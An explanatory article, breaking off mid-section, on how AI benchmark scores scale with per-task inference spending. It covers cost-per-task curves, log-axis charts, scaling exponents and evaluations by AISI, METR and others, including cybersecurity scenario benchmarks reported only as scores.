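# Extrapolating AI benchmark performance against spending: whether cost-per-task curves predict future capability

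## What is a cost-per-task curve?

A cost-per-task curve plots an artificial intelligence system's score on a set of test problems (vertical axis) against the cost of running it per problem (horizontal axis). Such charts became standard after December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model set a record on the ARC-AGI puzzles at high cost. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then required every reported result to include efficiency, in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

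Forecasters extend these curves past the last measured point. If a system solves half the problems at $10 each, they want to know how many it would solve at $1,000 each, or how many next year's system will solve at $10 each. These questions require different curves, but people often use the curve for one to answer the other.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programs to repair or errands to run on a website, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. These scores are hard to do arithmetic on because, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) points out, most have no natural units. How much progress a rise from 40% to 50% represents depends on the tasks in the set, and it may be less than a rise from 80% to 90% represents.

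These systems are language models with software around them. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is roughly 400 tokens. Providers charge by the token at public list prices, usually with a higher rate for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. The written text can include long stretches of internal reasoning that the user never sees. The cost of a task is the number of tokens read and the number written, each multiplied by its rate and then added together. For example, if a model reads 400,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes 50,000 at $10 per million, the task costs 80 cents for reading and 50 cents for writing, or $1.30 in total.

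Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference compute (also called test-time compute) is the computation this takes. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every later use, whereas each task adds a new inference cost. Some charts put tokens on the horizontal axis and others put dollars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a dollar figure depends on the contract, the provider and the date, which makes token counts easier to compare across settings. But token prices differ between models, and a higher price per token does not necessarily make a task more expensive. On *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents learn in unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 at a lower total cost despite its higher token prices, partly because it used about a quarter fewer tokens.

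A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies tools such as a command line or a web browser, keeps notes, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The scaffold can affect both the score and the cost. In the same tests, Kimi K3 performed better and cost less with a better-suited scaffold than with rival designs that called the model for every action and kept feeding it stored memories and records of past play. So a point on a cost curve represents a model and scaffold together, even when it is labeled with only the model's name.

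One measure of performance, the time horizon, does have natural units. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The evaluation group METR devised it and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt the tasks while being timed, and an AI agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success changes with task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the agent often takes much less time. Nearly all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that its present set cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours.

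### Why one model has many scores

A model's token budget is the maximum number of tokens it may use on one attempt at a task. Raising the budget often raises the score, even though the model is unchanged.

Success rates rise with spending partly because a small budget cuts some attempts short. An agent that needs three million tokens for a task will fail every time under a limit of two million. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the tokens an agent needs in software and cybersecurity rise with the time a skilled human would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Spare tokens also let a model check its answer and correct mistakes, or let the scaffold run separate attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about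 89%. This helps only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Real attempts by one model also tend to repeat the same errors, so they are less independent than the formula assumes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) thus centrally argues that a low score may reflect the limits testers set more than the model's ability. Evaluators still have reasons to set limits. AISI caps its narrow cybersecurity tests at 2.5 million tokens, although it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap because without it the newest models pass too many tasks for anyone to compute their time horizons, and because a common cap keeps models comparable.

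The plateau of a cost-per-task curve is the stretch where more spending brings almost no further gain. Users can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, found that more reasoning sometimes added time and cost without improving the score.

### Four charts that share a name

Writers use "cost curve" for at least four different charts. Two of them plot performance against cost or tokens per task, which is the strict sense of the term and the one used from here on. The other two plot cost against date.

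The simplest cost-per-task curve plots one model's score at rising budgets. It shows what an existing model would do for someone willing to spend more. A safety evaluator wants to know this when considering a well-funded attacker, and a company wants to know it when considering its hardest problems. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Because the curve covers only one model, it provides no information about next year's model.

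A cost frontier is a different line, drawn through the models that no other model beats on both score and cost at a given date. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that two models tied at 97.4% on CORE-Bench, a test of agents' ability to reproduce scientific results, but one cost about 60% less. The more expensive model is therefore not on the frontier. The frontier shows the best score available at each cost, not how much any one model would improve with more spending. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld2, the frontier in *cua-speedrun* runs from Muse Spark 1.3, at 34.0% for an estimated $0.39 per task, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 59.9% for $2.91, and on to more expensive systems. A line through those two points rises by about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost, but moving along it requires changing models. Muse Spark might score well below that line with seven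 times the budget. Some charts show both kinds of line, such as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots many systems by score and cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. Those connecting lines typically flatten as cost increases.

Another kind of curve tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, say 60% on some benchmark, month by month. It can help predict when something AI can already do at great expense will become cheap enough for ordinary use, but not when AI will reach a score that no system has yet reached. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost fell roughly five- to tenfold a year on several benchmarks. At that pace, a $1,000 result would cost $1 after three years at the faster rate, or a little over four at the slower one.

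The cost of achieving the record score, by contrast, has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of the run that sets each new record increases by somewhere between three- and eighteenfold a year. This is compatible with the falling cost of a fixed score. If a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times more of it, the record costs ten times as much as before. This chart bears on whether headline progress is affordable and how long it can continue. The philosopher Toby Ord compares records bought with ever-higher spending to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is a reply to a related argument of Ord's, on the grounds that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls fast. That is true, but it concerns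 the other chart, which tracks the cost of a fixed score.

Inference costs may also rise only because the tasks are larger, just as a human would charge more for a week's work than for an hour's. To distinguish this from spending more on a given task, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses a cost ratio, which is the cost of inference divided by what a person would be paid for that task. If an agent costs $50 to run on a job for which a contractor would charge $200, the cost ratio is 0.25.

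### What a logarithmic axis hides

The cost axis on these charts is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the gap from $1 to $10 is as wide as the gap from $10 to $100. Because costs run from cents to thousands of dollars, an ordinary axis would crowd most of the points against the left edge.

If a model scores 30% at $1 per task and gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold rise in spending, its score is 30 + 10 log₁₀(cost), which gives 40% at $10, 50% at $100, 60% at $1,000 and 70% at $10,000. With cost on a logarithmic axis, these five points are evenly spaced along a straight line. The step from $1 to $10 looks the same as the step from $1,000 to $10,000, although the first adds $9 per task and the second adds $9,000.

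If the same chart is drawn with a linear axis of the same width, ending at $10,000, the $1,000 point lies 2 centimetres from the left, the $100 point lies 2 millimetres from the left, and the two cheapest points are indistinguishable from the vertical axis. The line rises steeply from 30% to 60% in the first 2 centimetres, then flattens and gains only 10 points over the remaining 18. Raising the score by one more point costs an extra 26 cents per task when spending is $1 a task, and an extra $259 when it is $1,000.

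Both drawings are correct. In familiar logarithmic charts, such as those showing the number of transistors on a chip over time, the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) stresses that when the cost axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that costs must grow exponentially to produce steady gains. The line also can't stay straight forever. The formula for the imaginary model reaches 100% at $10 million per task and then gives impossible scores, whereas a real curve has to level off at or below 100%, so its full shape is a stretched S. The middle of the S, from about 20% to about 80%, can look quite straight, and analysts are most likely to fit a straight line there.

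If every token becomes ten times cheaper, the whole line moves 5 centimetres to the left on this axis and keeps its slope. The imaginary model then scores 10 points higher at any budget. Forethought ranks such a shift below a steeper slope or a higher plateau, because it divides the cost by a constant but the cost still grows exponentially.

### Three unknowns

Anyone using these charts to forecast what AI will do at a given date and cost has to supply three things that the charts do not determine.

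Extrapolating a cost-per-task curve requires an assumption about its shape beyond the last measured point. For a quantity with natural units, such as the time horizon, forecasters often assume a power law, in which performance grows as the budget raised to some power α, the scaling exponent. Multiplying performance by m then requires multiplying the budget by m^(1/α). Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon at $10 per task. Extending it eightfold, to sixteen hours, would cost $80 per task if α is 1, $640 if α is 1/2, and $5,120 if α is 1/3. If the curve plateaus at ten hours, no budget would extend the horizon to sixteen.

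The curve also shifts as developers release better models and providers cut their prices. The speed of this shift is the second unknown, so a forecaster who knew today's exponent exactly would still have to guess where the curve will be in two years. Its shape may change too. AISI finds that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a slope fitted to last year's model may be too shallow for this year's.

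The remaining unknown is how much people actually spend, because published costs mostly come from list prices, which not all customers pay. Fortune (2026), citing the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported that the effective price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Some of that drop probably reflects a move to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of usage fell over the late summer, so the figures are a poor guide to the price of any single model. Developers pay for chips and electricity instead, and they can run their own models at budgets they never disclose. An error in the cost shifts a point sideways on the chart. For the imaginary model, a tenfold error is equivalent to 10 points, as is a tenfold price cut. If its successor scores 10 points higher and no reliable cost is available, readers cannot tell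 whether the new model is ten times as efficient or the developer spent ten times as much.

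## Do scores keep rising as more is spent on each task?

Scores on many tasks keep rising for as far as anyone has measured. In tests by AISI, most models' scores on cybersecurity, command-line and mathematics problems were still rising when attempts hit their limits of 10 million tokens or more. On medical questions, models stopped improving before 16,000 tokens. Anyone who extends a cost-per-task curve is therefore guessing how scores on that type of task respond to more spending. They also have to judge whether a flat stretch is due to the model or the rules of the test.

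### AISI's tests on seven benchmarks

The fullest evidence comes from a June 2026 paper by McFadyen and colleagues, which covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three successive Claude Opus models from Anthropic and three successive GPT-5 models from OpenAI, attempted five benchmarks under the same conditions. The benchmarks cover command-line tasks (TerminalBench), changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many disciplines (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), and medical conversations graded against doctors' checklists (HealthBench). The paper also reuses AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 self-contained challenges, and five attempted The Last Ones, a single long exercise on a simulated corporate network.

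Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five more with it, except on the cybersecurity benchmarks, where all attempts had feedback. Token budgets ranged from 5 million per attempt on HLE to 100 million on The Last Ones. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold replaced older material with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Without feedback, it received only a note that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. On the five main benchmarks, a separate language model also ended any attempt with three or more equivalent answers in a row.

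In these curves, an attempt counts as a success from the moment the first correct answer appears. This is generous in the runs without feedback, because a model still gets credit if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual published budget range and AISI's limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

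| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to rise beyond the budgets already in use. For SWE-Bench Pro, that looks right on either measure. But TerminalBench gained 1.3 points (plus or minus 1.0) from a budget only 37% larger, which is about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add around nine points, though the margin of error makes this estimate rough. The usual budget is also already high for TerminalBench,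 because it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI measured from a lower starting point and reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The FrontierMath figure also warrants caution, because AISI used only 12 problems. The average gain was therefore only about 1.4 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

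The researchers judged whether a curve had flattened by its growth over the last doubling of the budget. They called growth weak if it was slower than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the doubling. By this standard, a curve that gains two points per tenfold increase has not plateaued, even though moving from 50% to 60% at that rate would take 100,000 times as many tokens, which would be too expensive to be worthwhile.

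All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short cybersecurity challenges were still improving at the limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On HLE without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench all six were flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and a model answering a medical question has no equivalent test.

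### What newer models gain from a larger budget

Newer models finished higher than older ones on nearly every benchmark, but their curves were not always steeper. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 for the short cybersecurity challenges, 0.60 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for HLE and HealthBench. Most of these correlations rest on six models, so only the cybersecurity result is strong.

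A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. According to their regressions, the share of tasks within reach grew between the oldest and newest models by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cybersecurity challenges and 25 on TerminalBench, but only about 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Consistency also improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

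Token savings varied more across benchmarks. On the tasks each could solve, the newest models wrote about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest for the cybersecurity challenges, two-thirds as many for TerminalBench and four-fifths as many for SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear saving for FrontierMath or HLE. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 27 cybersecurity challenges that every model could solve. On those, the newest models used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

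Spending more on an older model will not necessarily bring it up to a newer model's score, because much of the improvement came from newer models solving tasks that older ones could not. On FrontierMath, the older models' curves went flat well below the newer ones'. If newer models were only cheaper to run, each new curve would be the old one shifted left on the logarithmic cost axis, and last year's model could match this year's with a large enough budget.

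AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The models in these tests are no longer the latest. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that two more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher on the FrontierML benchmark with larger budgets, though those budgets included more data as well as more compute.

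### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with a budget of 10 million tokens to ten attempts with 1 million each. They counted a task as solved by the short attempts if any of the ten solved it.

Splitting the budget across several attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench (scored here as pass or fail). On the other three benchmarks the gain was between 3 and 6 points. The smallest total budget at which splitting helped was about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, but at least 5 million on TerminalBench, 9 million on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Short attempts at a long programming task end before they make useful progress, so running more of them doesn't help.

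The HealthBench gain is probably inflated. A small language model graded the answers, and it scored 17% of the submissions that the researchers rechecked well above the level that two stronger models agreed on. It scored a similar share too low. The researchers argue that these errors cancel, which would be true of an average, but here one passing grade in ten attempts is enough, so each attempt adds another chance of passing through a grading error. HLE does not have this problem, since the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

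On every benchmark, newer models gained less from splitting a budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. The best way to spend a given sum therefore changes from one generation to the next, and the curve for one way of spending it may flatten while the curve for another is still rising.

### Cybersecurity tasks at up to 100 million tokens

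The strongest case for continued gains comes from long cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the other network, an industrial system, has seven. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

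Newer models raised scores much more than higher spending on each task did. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose almost sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6.

The curve can rise only while there are steps left to complete. The best run in that study finished 22 of the 32 steps. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole corporate exercise in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. McFadyen and colleagues found that on The Last Ones, this model's curve levelled off near the top, while that of the much weaker Sonnet 4.5 levelled off near the bottom. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has little left to gain or that it is stuck. According to AISI, no model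 finished the exercise on fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, looked at larger collections of shorter tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. Each doubling of AISI's budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until recently, extra budget seldom changed results, but models released since November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

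The gains may be this regular partly because of the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a model can complete more of them as its budget grows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 20 need between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, 20 need between 1 million and 10 million, and 20 need between 10 million and 100 million. A capable model will gain 20 points with each tenfold increase across that range, and its curve will be a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Without the last group of tasks, the same model's score would plateau at 10 million tokens. The slope therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model, and a slope measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

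At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular proposes judging such spending by the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if 100 attempts cost $200 in total and 20 succeed, each success costs $10. If a higher limit raises the total to $1,000 and 40 succeed, each success costs $25. The score has doubled, but the 20 additional successes cost $40 each. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed, and later rises because attempts that will fail anyway run longer. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be well below any budget at which scores level off.

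AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that the pattern may not extend beyond cybersecurity. It notes that METR's results suggest the pattern does not hold for some software tasks.

### A plateau in every release period

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) points the other way. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the paper, which was written on a fellowship there and is not a statement of MIRI's views. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would limit the computation used to train AI systems. Such a limit would be easy to evade if someone could make a modestly trained model far more capable through inference spending alone. Ruiloba Portilla examines whether this is possible.

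Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on four benchmarks: HLE, GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each half-year of model releases, the analysis sorts the results into eight bands by tokens used, averages the ten best scores in each band, and draws a line through the averages. The lines for later releases are higher, and their best scores generally come at higher token counts, but in every period the line flattens or turns down.

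This conflicts with AISI's findings less than it seems to. Part of the evidence is that each additional token brings a smaller gain, but that is also true of AISI's results, which form straight lines on a logarithmic axis. Gains can keep shrinking in this way indefinitely without scores reaching a plateau.

The flattening is a stronger claim, but these lines connect different models, so they resemble the cost frontier more than the curve of any single model. A point far to the right represents models that happen to write a lot, and some of those are weak. Averaging the ten best results in each band also filters out weak results where a band is crowded, but not where it has only four. If few models use very many tokens, the line will tend to dip at that end even if they would all benefit from a larger budget.

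The two studies also cover very different amounts of spending. Ruiloba Portilla reports token totals for a whole benchmark, and one of the larger totals cited for GPQA Diamond is 1.6 million, or at most about 8,000 tokens for each of its 198 questions. AISI allowed 5 million or more tokens for a single attempt. GPQA Diamond and AIME consist of self-contained questions, with no program to run or network to explore. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts. The studies largely agree on HLE, the only benchmark both used. Without feedback, the curves flattened there for most of the models AISI tested, and neither study found consistently steeper curves for newer models.

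Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten must use about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to make up for it. The estimate comes from the number of tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of only 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both 1.4 and 1.16 fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier.

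Whichever rate is right, it describes one score on one benchmark, and the training compute of most commercial models is an estimate, so extrapolating far from it would be unwise. Making up for a thousandfold gap in training would take about 3,000 times as much inference at the lower rate and 16,000 times as much at the higher one, assuming the smaller model's score keeps rising throughout. Ruiloba Portilla expects it to flatten first. AISI's results on FrontierMath give some support to that view because the older models stopped improving, although those models differed in more than the amount of training.

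### Spending beyond what the model saw in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that a model might stop benefiting from more tokens because of how it was trained. Developers teach models to reason by having them practise on problems. Some models improve with extra spending only up to roughly the most computation they used on any one problem in training. If such a model never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens in training, giving it a million would not help. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were like this. Other models keep improving past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

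Tillman sets a boundary, N, so that 99% of training computation goes to problems that use no more than N each. The boundary isn't simply the maximum used on any problem, because a single enormous practice problem would raise that maximum without teaching the model much. A model shows compute extrapolation if spending more computation in the same way keeps improving its performance beyond N.

Two numbers describe how well performance keeps improving beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier part of the curve would predict. Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, and a model reaches 40% there after gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens. The trend predicts 50% at 1 million tokens. If the model scores 46%, it has gained 6 of the expected 10 points, so the slope is 0.6. If the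 score stops rising at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20. Tillman expects the slope to shrink as spending moves further past N, and thinks the ceiling may be extremely high or absent in many cases.

Developers do not publish N, which makes forecasting difficult. If measurements stop near the limit of training, a curve may look straight across the whole measured range and then bend just beyond it. Tillman dates developers' progress with compute extrapolation to the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some domains. This fits the finding by AISI and Irregular that models began to use very large budgets in November 2025, but developers may simply have started training on longer problems. In that case N is now larger, and the gains will end at the new N. If the models are extrapolating, the gains could go on much longer. Results from outside the companies cannot yet distinguish these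 possibilities.

Scores may also depend on the scaffold. AISI's scaffold summarised the record whenever it grew past 130,000 tokens, so a run of 50 million tokens consisted of many segments of fairly ordinary length. This may partly explain how models keep working so far beyond their usual budgets. Tillman expects better handling of long records to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

### When a flat curve belongs to the test

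A plateau may also come from the rules of the test. In AISI's HLE results without feedback, 98% of attempts ended because the model had repeated the same answer, and only 2% reached the 5-million-token limit. On HealthBench, no attempt without feedback reached the limit. At the flat right-hand end of these curves, most attempts were already over, and the curve carries their final scores forward. On TerminalBench, where every model was still improving, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

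A model that gives the same answer three times may be unable to produce a better one, and in that sense the plateau reflects the model's own limit. But the same models did much better on HLE when they could start afresh, as in the comparison with ten short attempts, or when they were told that an answer was wrong. Submitting repeated answers raised their HLE score by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points with it. Which curve is relevant depends on the use, since a programmer with good automatic tests can supply that feedback but a patient with a medical question usually can't.

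Sometimes the agent stops before its time runs out. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to do better. The post also reports that single attempts typically levelled off on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. The researchers expected the same when they combined many attempts, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Agents on RE-Bench can see their own scores as they work, so a simple scaffold could run many short attempts in sequence and keep the best, removing the plateau without changing the model.

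The way evaluators draw the curve can also affect its shape. AISI read the scores for small budgets from the early part of long attempts. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, warns that this is not always equivalent to running separate short attempts, since an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. If an agent spends the early part of a long attempt preparing, the curve will understate what the agent could do on a small budget and overstate the benefit of a large one. METR says the size of this effect is unknown.

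An evaluator can investigate a plateau by raising the limit, allowing fresh starts, adding feedback or changing the scaffold. If the score changes, the test setup caused at least part of the plateau. If it does not, the model is a more likely cause, though some untried method might still help. These checks are expensive, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. Current reporting falls far short of this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for results on these benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a cost limit.

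## How well can the scaling exponent be known?

Nobody knows the scaling exponent well. The best public figures give a value of about 0.6 for one set of cybersecurity tasks, but they cover only two budgets. The value can differ for other tasks or for other ways of spending the same money.

Under the power law H ∝ B^α, where H is the time horizon and B the budget, a tenfold longer horizon requires 10^(1/α) times the budget. That is 10 times the budget when α is 1, 100 times when it is 0.5, and 10,000 times when it is 0.25. Small errors in α change the required budget most when α is low. If α is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the tenfold longer horizon requires 316 times the budget instead of 100, so forecast dates are very sensitive to α.

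Economists call an exponent like α an elasticity, meaning that a 1% larger budget gives a horizon about α% longer. In its review of ways to measure agents, METR treats the elasticity as a natural summary when returns to spending follow a power law, but warns that there may be no consistent relationship between spending and horizon.

### An exponent from two budgets

In July 2026, AISI published time horizons for narrow cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These horizons are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so they are shorter than the usual 50% horizons would be.

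The budget grew twentyfold while the single model's horizon grew sixfold and the frontier's grew sevenfold. The exponent is therefore log 6 / log 20, or 0.60, for the single model and log 7 / log 20, or 0.65, for the frontier. At those values, a tenfold longer horizon requires 46 times the budget for the single model and 35 times for the frontier.

Neither estimate has an error bar. Statisticians usually judge the uncertainty of a fitted slope by how far the data scatter around the line, but a line through two points always passes exactly through both. The uncertainty would have to be calculated from the uncertainty in the horizons, which AISI's post gives as round numbers without margins. If "around 40 minutes" means anything from 35 to 45 and "around 4 hours" anything from 3.5 to 4.5, rounding alone means α could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.68, and the tenfold longer horizon could cost between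 29 and 88 times as much. Sampling error adds to this, probably more at the larger budget, where the newest models pass so many of the tasks that few are left to show where the models start to fail.

Two points also cannot show whether the curve bends. Redwood Research expects a model's horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first, as a human contractor's output does, and then to level off as the tasks outgrow the model's ability, so α would start near 1 and fall towards zero. An extreme version of this curve fits the data for AISI's single model perfectly. The model's horizon could have grown in proportion to the budget up to 15 million tokens, reached 4 hours there, and stayed flat up to 50 million. At 500 million tokens, a constant exponent of 0.60 predicts a horizon of about 16 hours, whereas the bent curve predicts 4 hours. Measurements at 10 and 20 million tokens would have helped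 considerably to distinguish the two curves.

The exponent also seems to be changing quickly. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier horizon grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The AI news site The Decoder, reporting on AISI's post, gives the doubling time at the smaller budget as 67 to 91 days. At the middle of that range, the horizon doubles about 4.6 times a year at the smaller budget and 7.4 times at the larger one, so the ratio between the two horizons grows by 2.8 doublings a year. The larger budget is 20 times the smaller, or 4.3 doublings, so the exponent α rises by 2.8/4.3, or about 0.6, a year.

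That trend is too rough to extrapolate a year in either direction. Starting from 0.65, it would put α near zero a year ago and well above 1 a year from now, when doubling the budget would more than double the length of task a model could do. Still, the trend fits the earlier finding by AISI and Irregular that models seldom made use of very large budgets before November 2025.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

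AISI's post offers a second way to estimate the exponent. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the researchers plotted the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed against the time a skilled human would take. They report that tokens grow as human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.7, a task ten times as long needs about five times the tokens. If running out of tokens were the only thing that stopped a model, α would be the reciprocal of this power, between 1 and 1.4. That is about twice the value estimated from the horizons.

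The same footnote illustrates the fitted power with figures that do not match it. In its example, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which requires a power of 1.7 and an α of 0.59. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the power is 1.9 and α is 0.53. Even if the first step is only from just under 10,000 tokens to 1 million, the power must be above 1.1. The figures are, however, consistent with the horizons. AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

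The fitted power may be too low, for two reasons. Human completion times, plotted on the horizontal axis, are noisy, and noise in that variable flattens a fitted line. The chart also leaves out every task that no model solved. This excludes long tasks that would have needed more tokens than the limit allowed but keeps long tasks with shortcuts that use few tokens, so the chart understates how many tokens long tasks need.

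Even a perfect version of this relationship would differ from α, though. It describes the fewest tokens with which any model succeeds, whereas a horizon requires one model to succeed four times in five. An agent may finish a ten-hour task on 20 million tokens when everything goes well, but need far more on other attempts to recover from its mistakes. The token relationship leaves out these extra tokens needed for reliability, which α includes.

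### Why repeated attempts produce a power law

Mathematicians can explain exactly where an exponent comes from when the budget is spent on repeated independent attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

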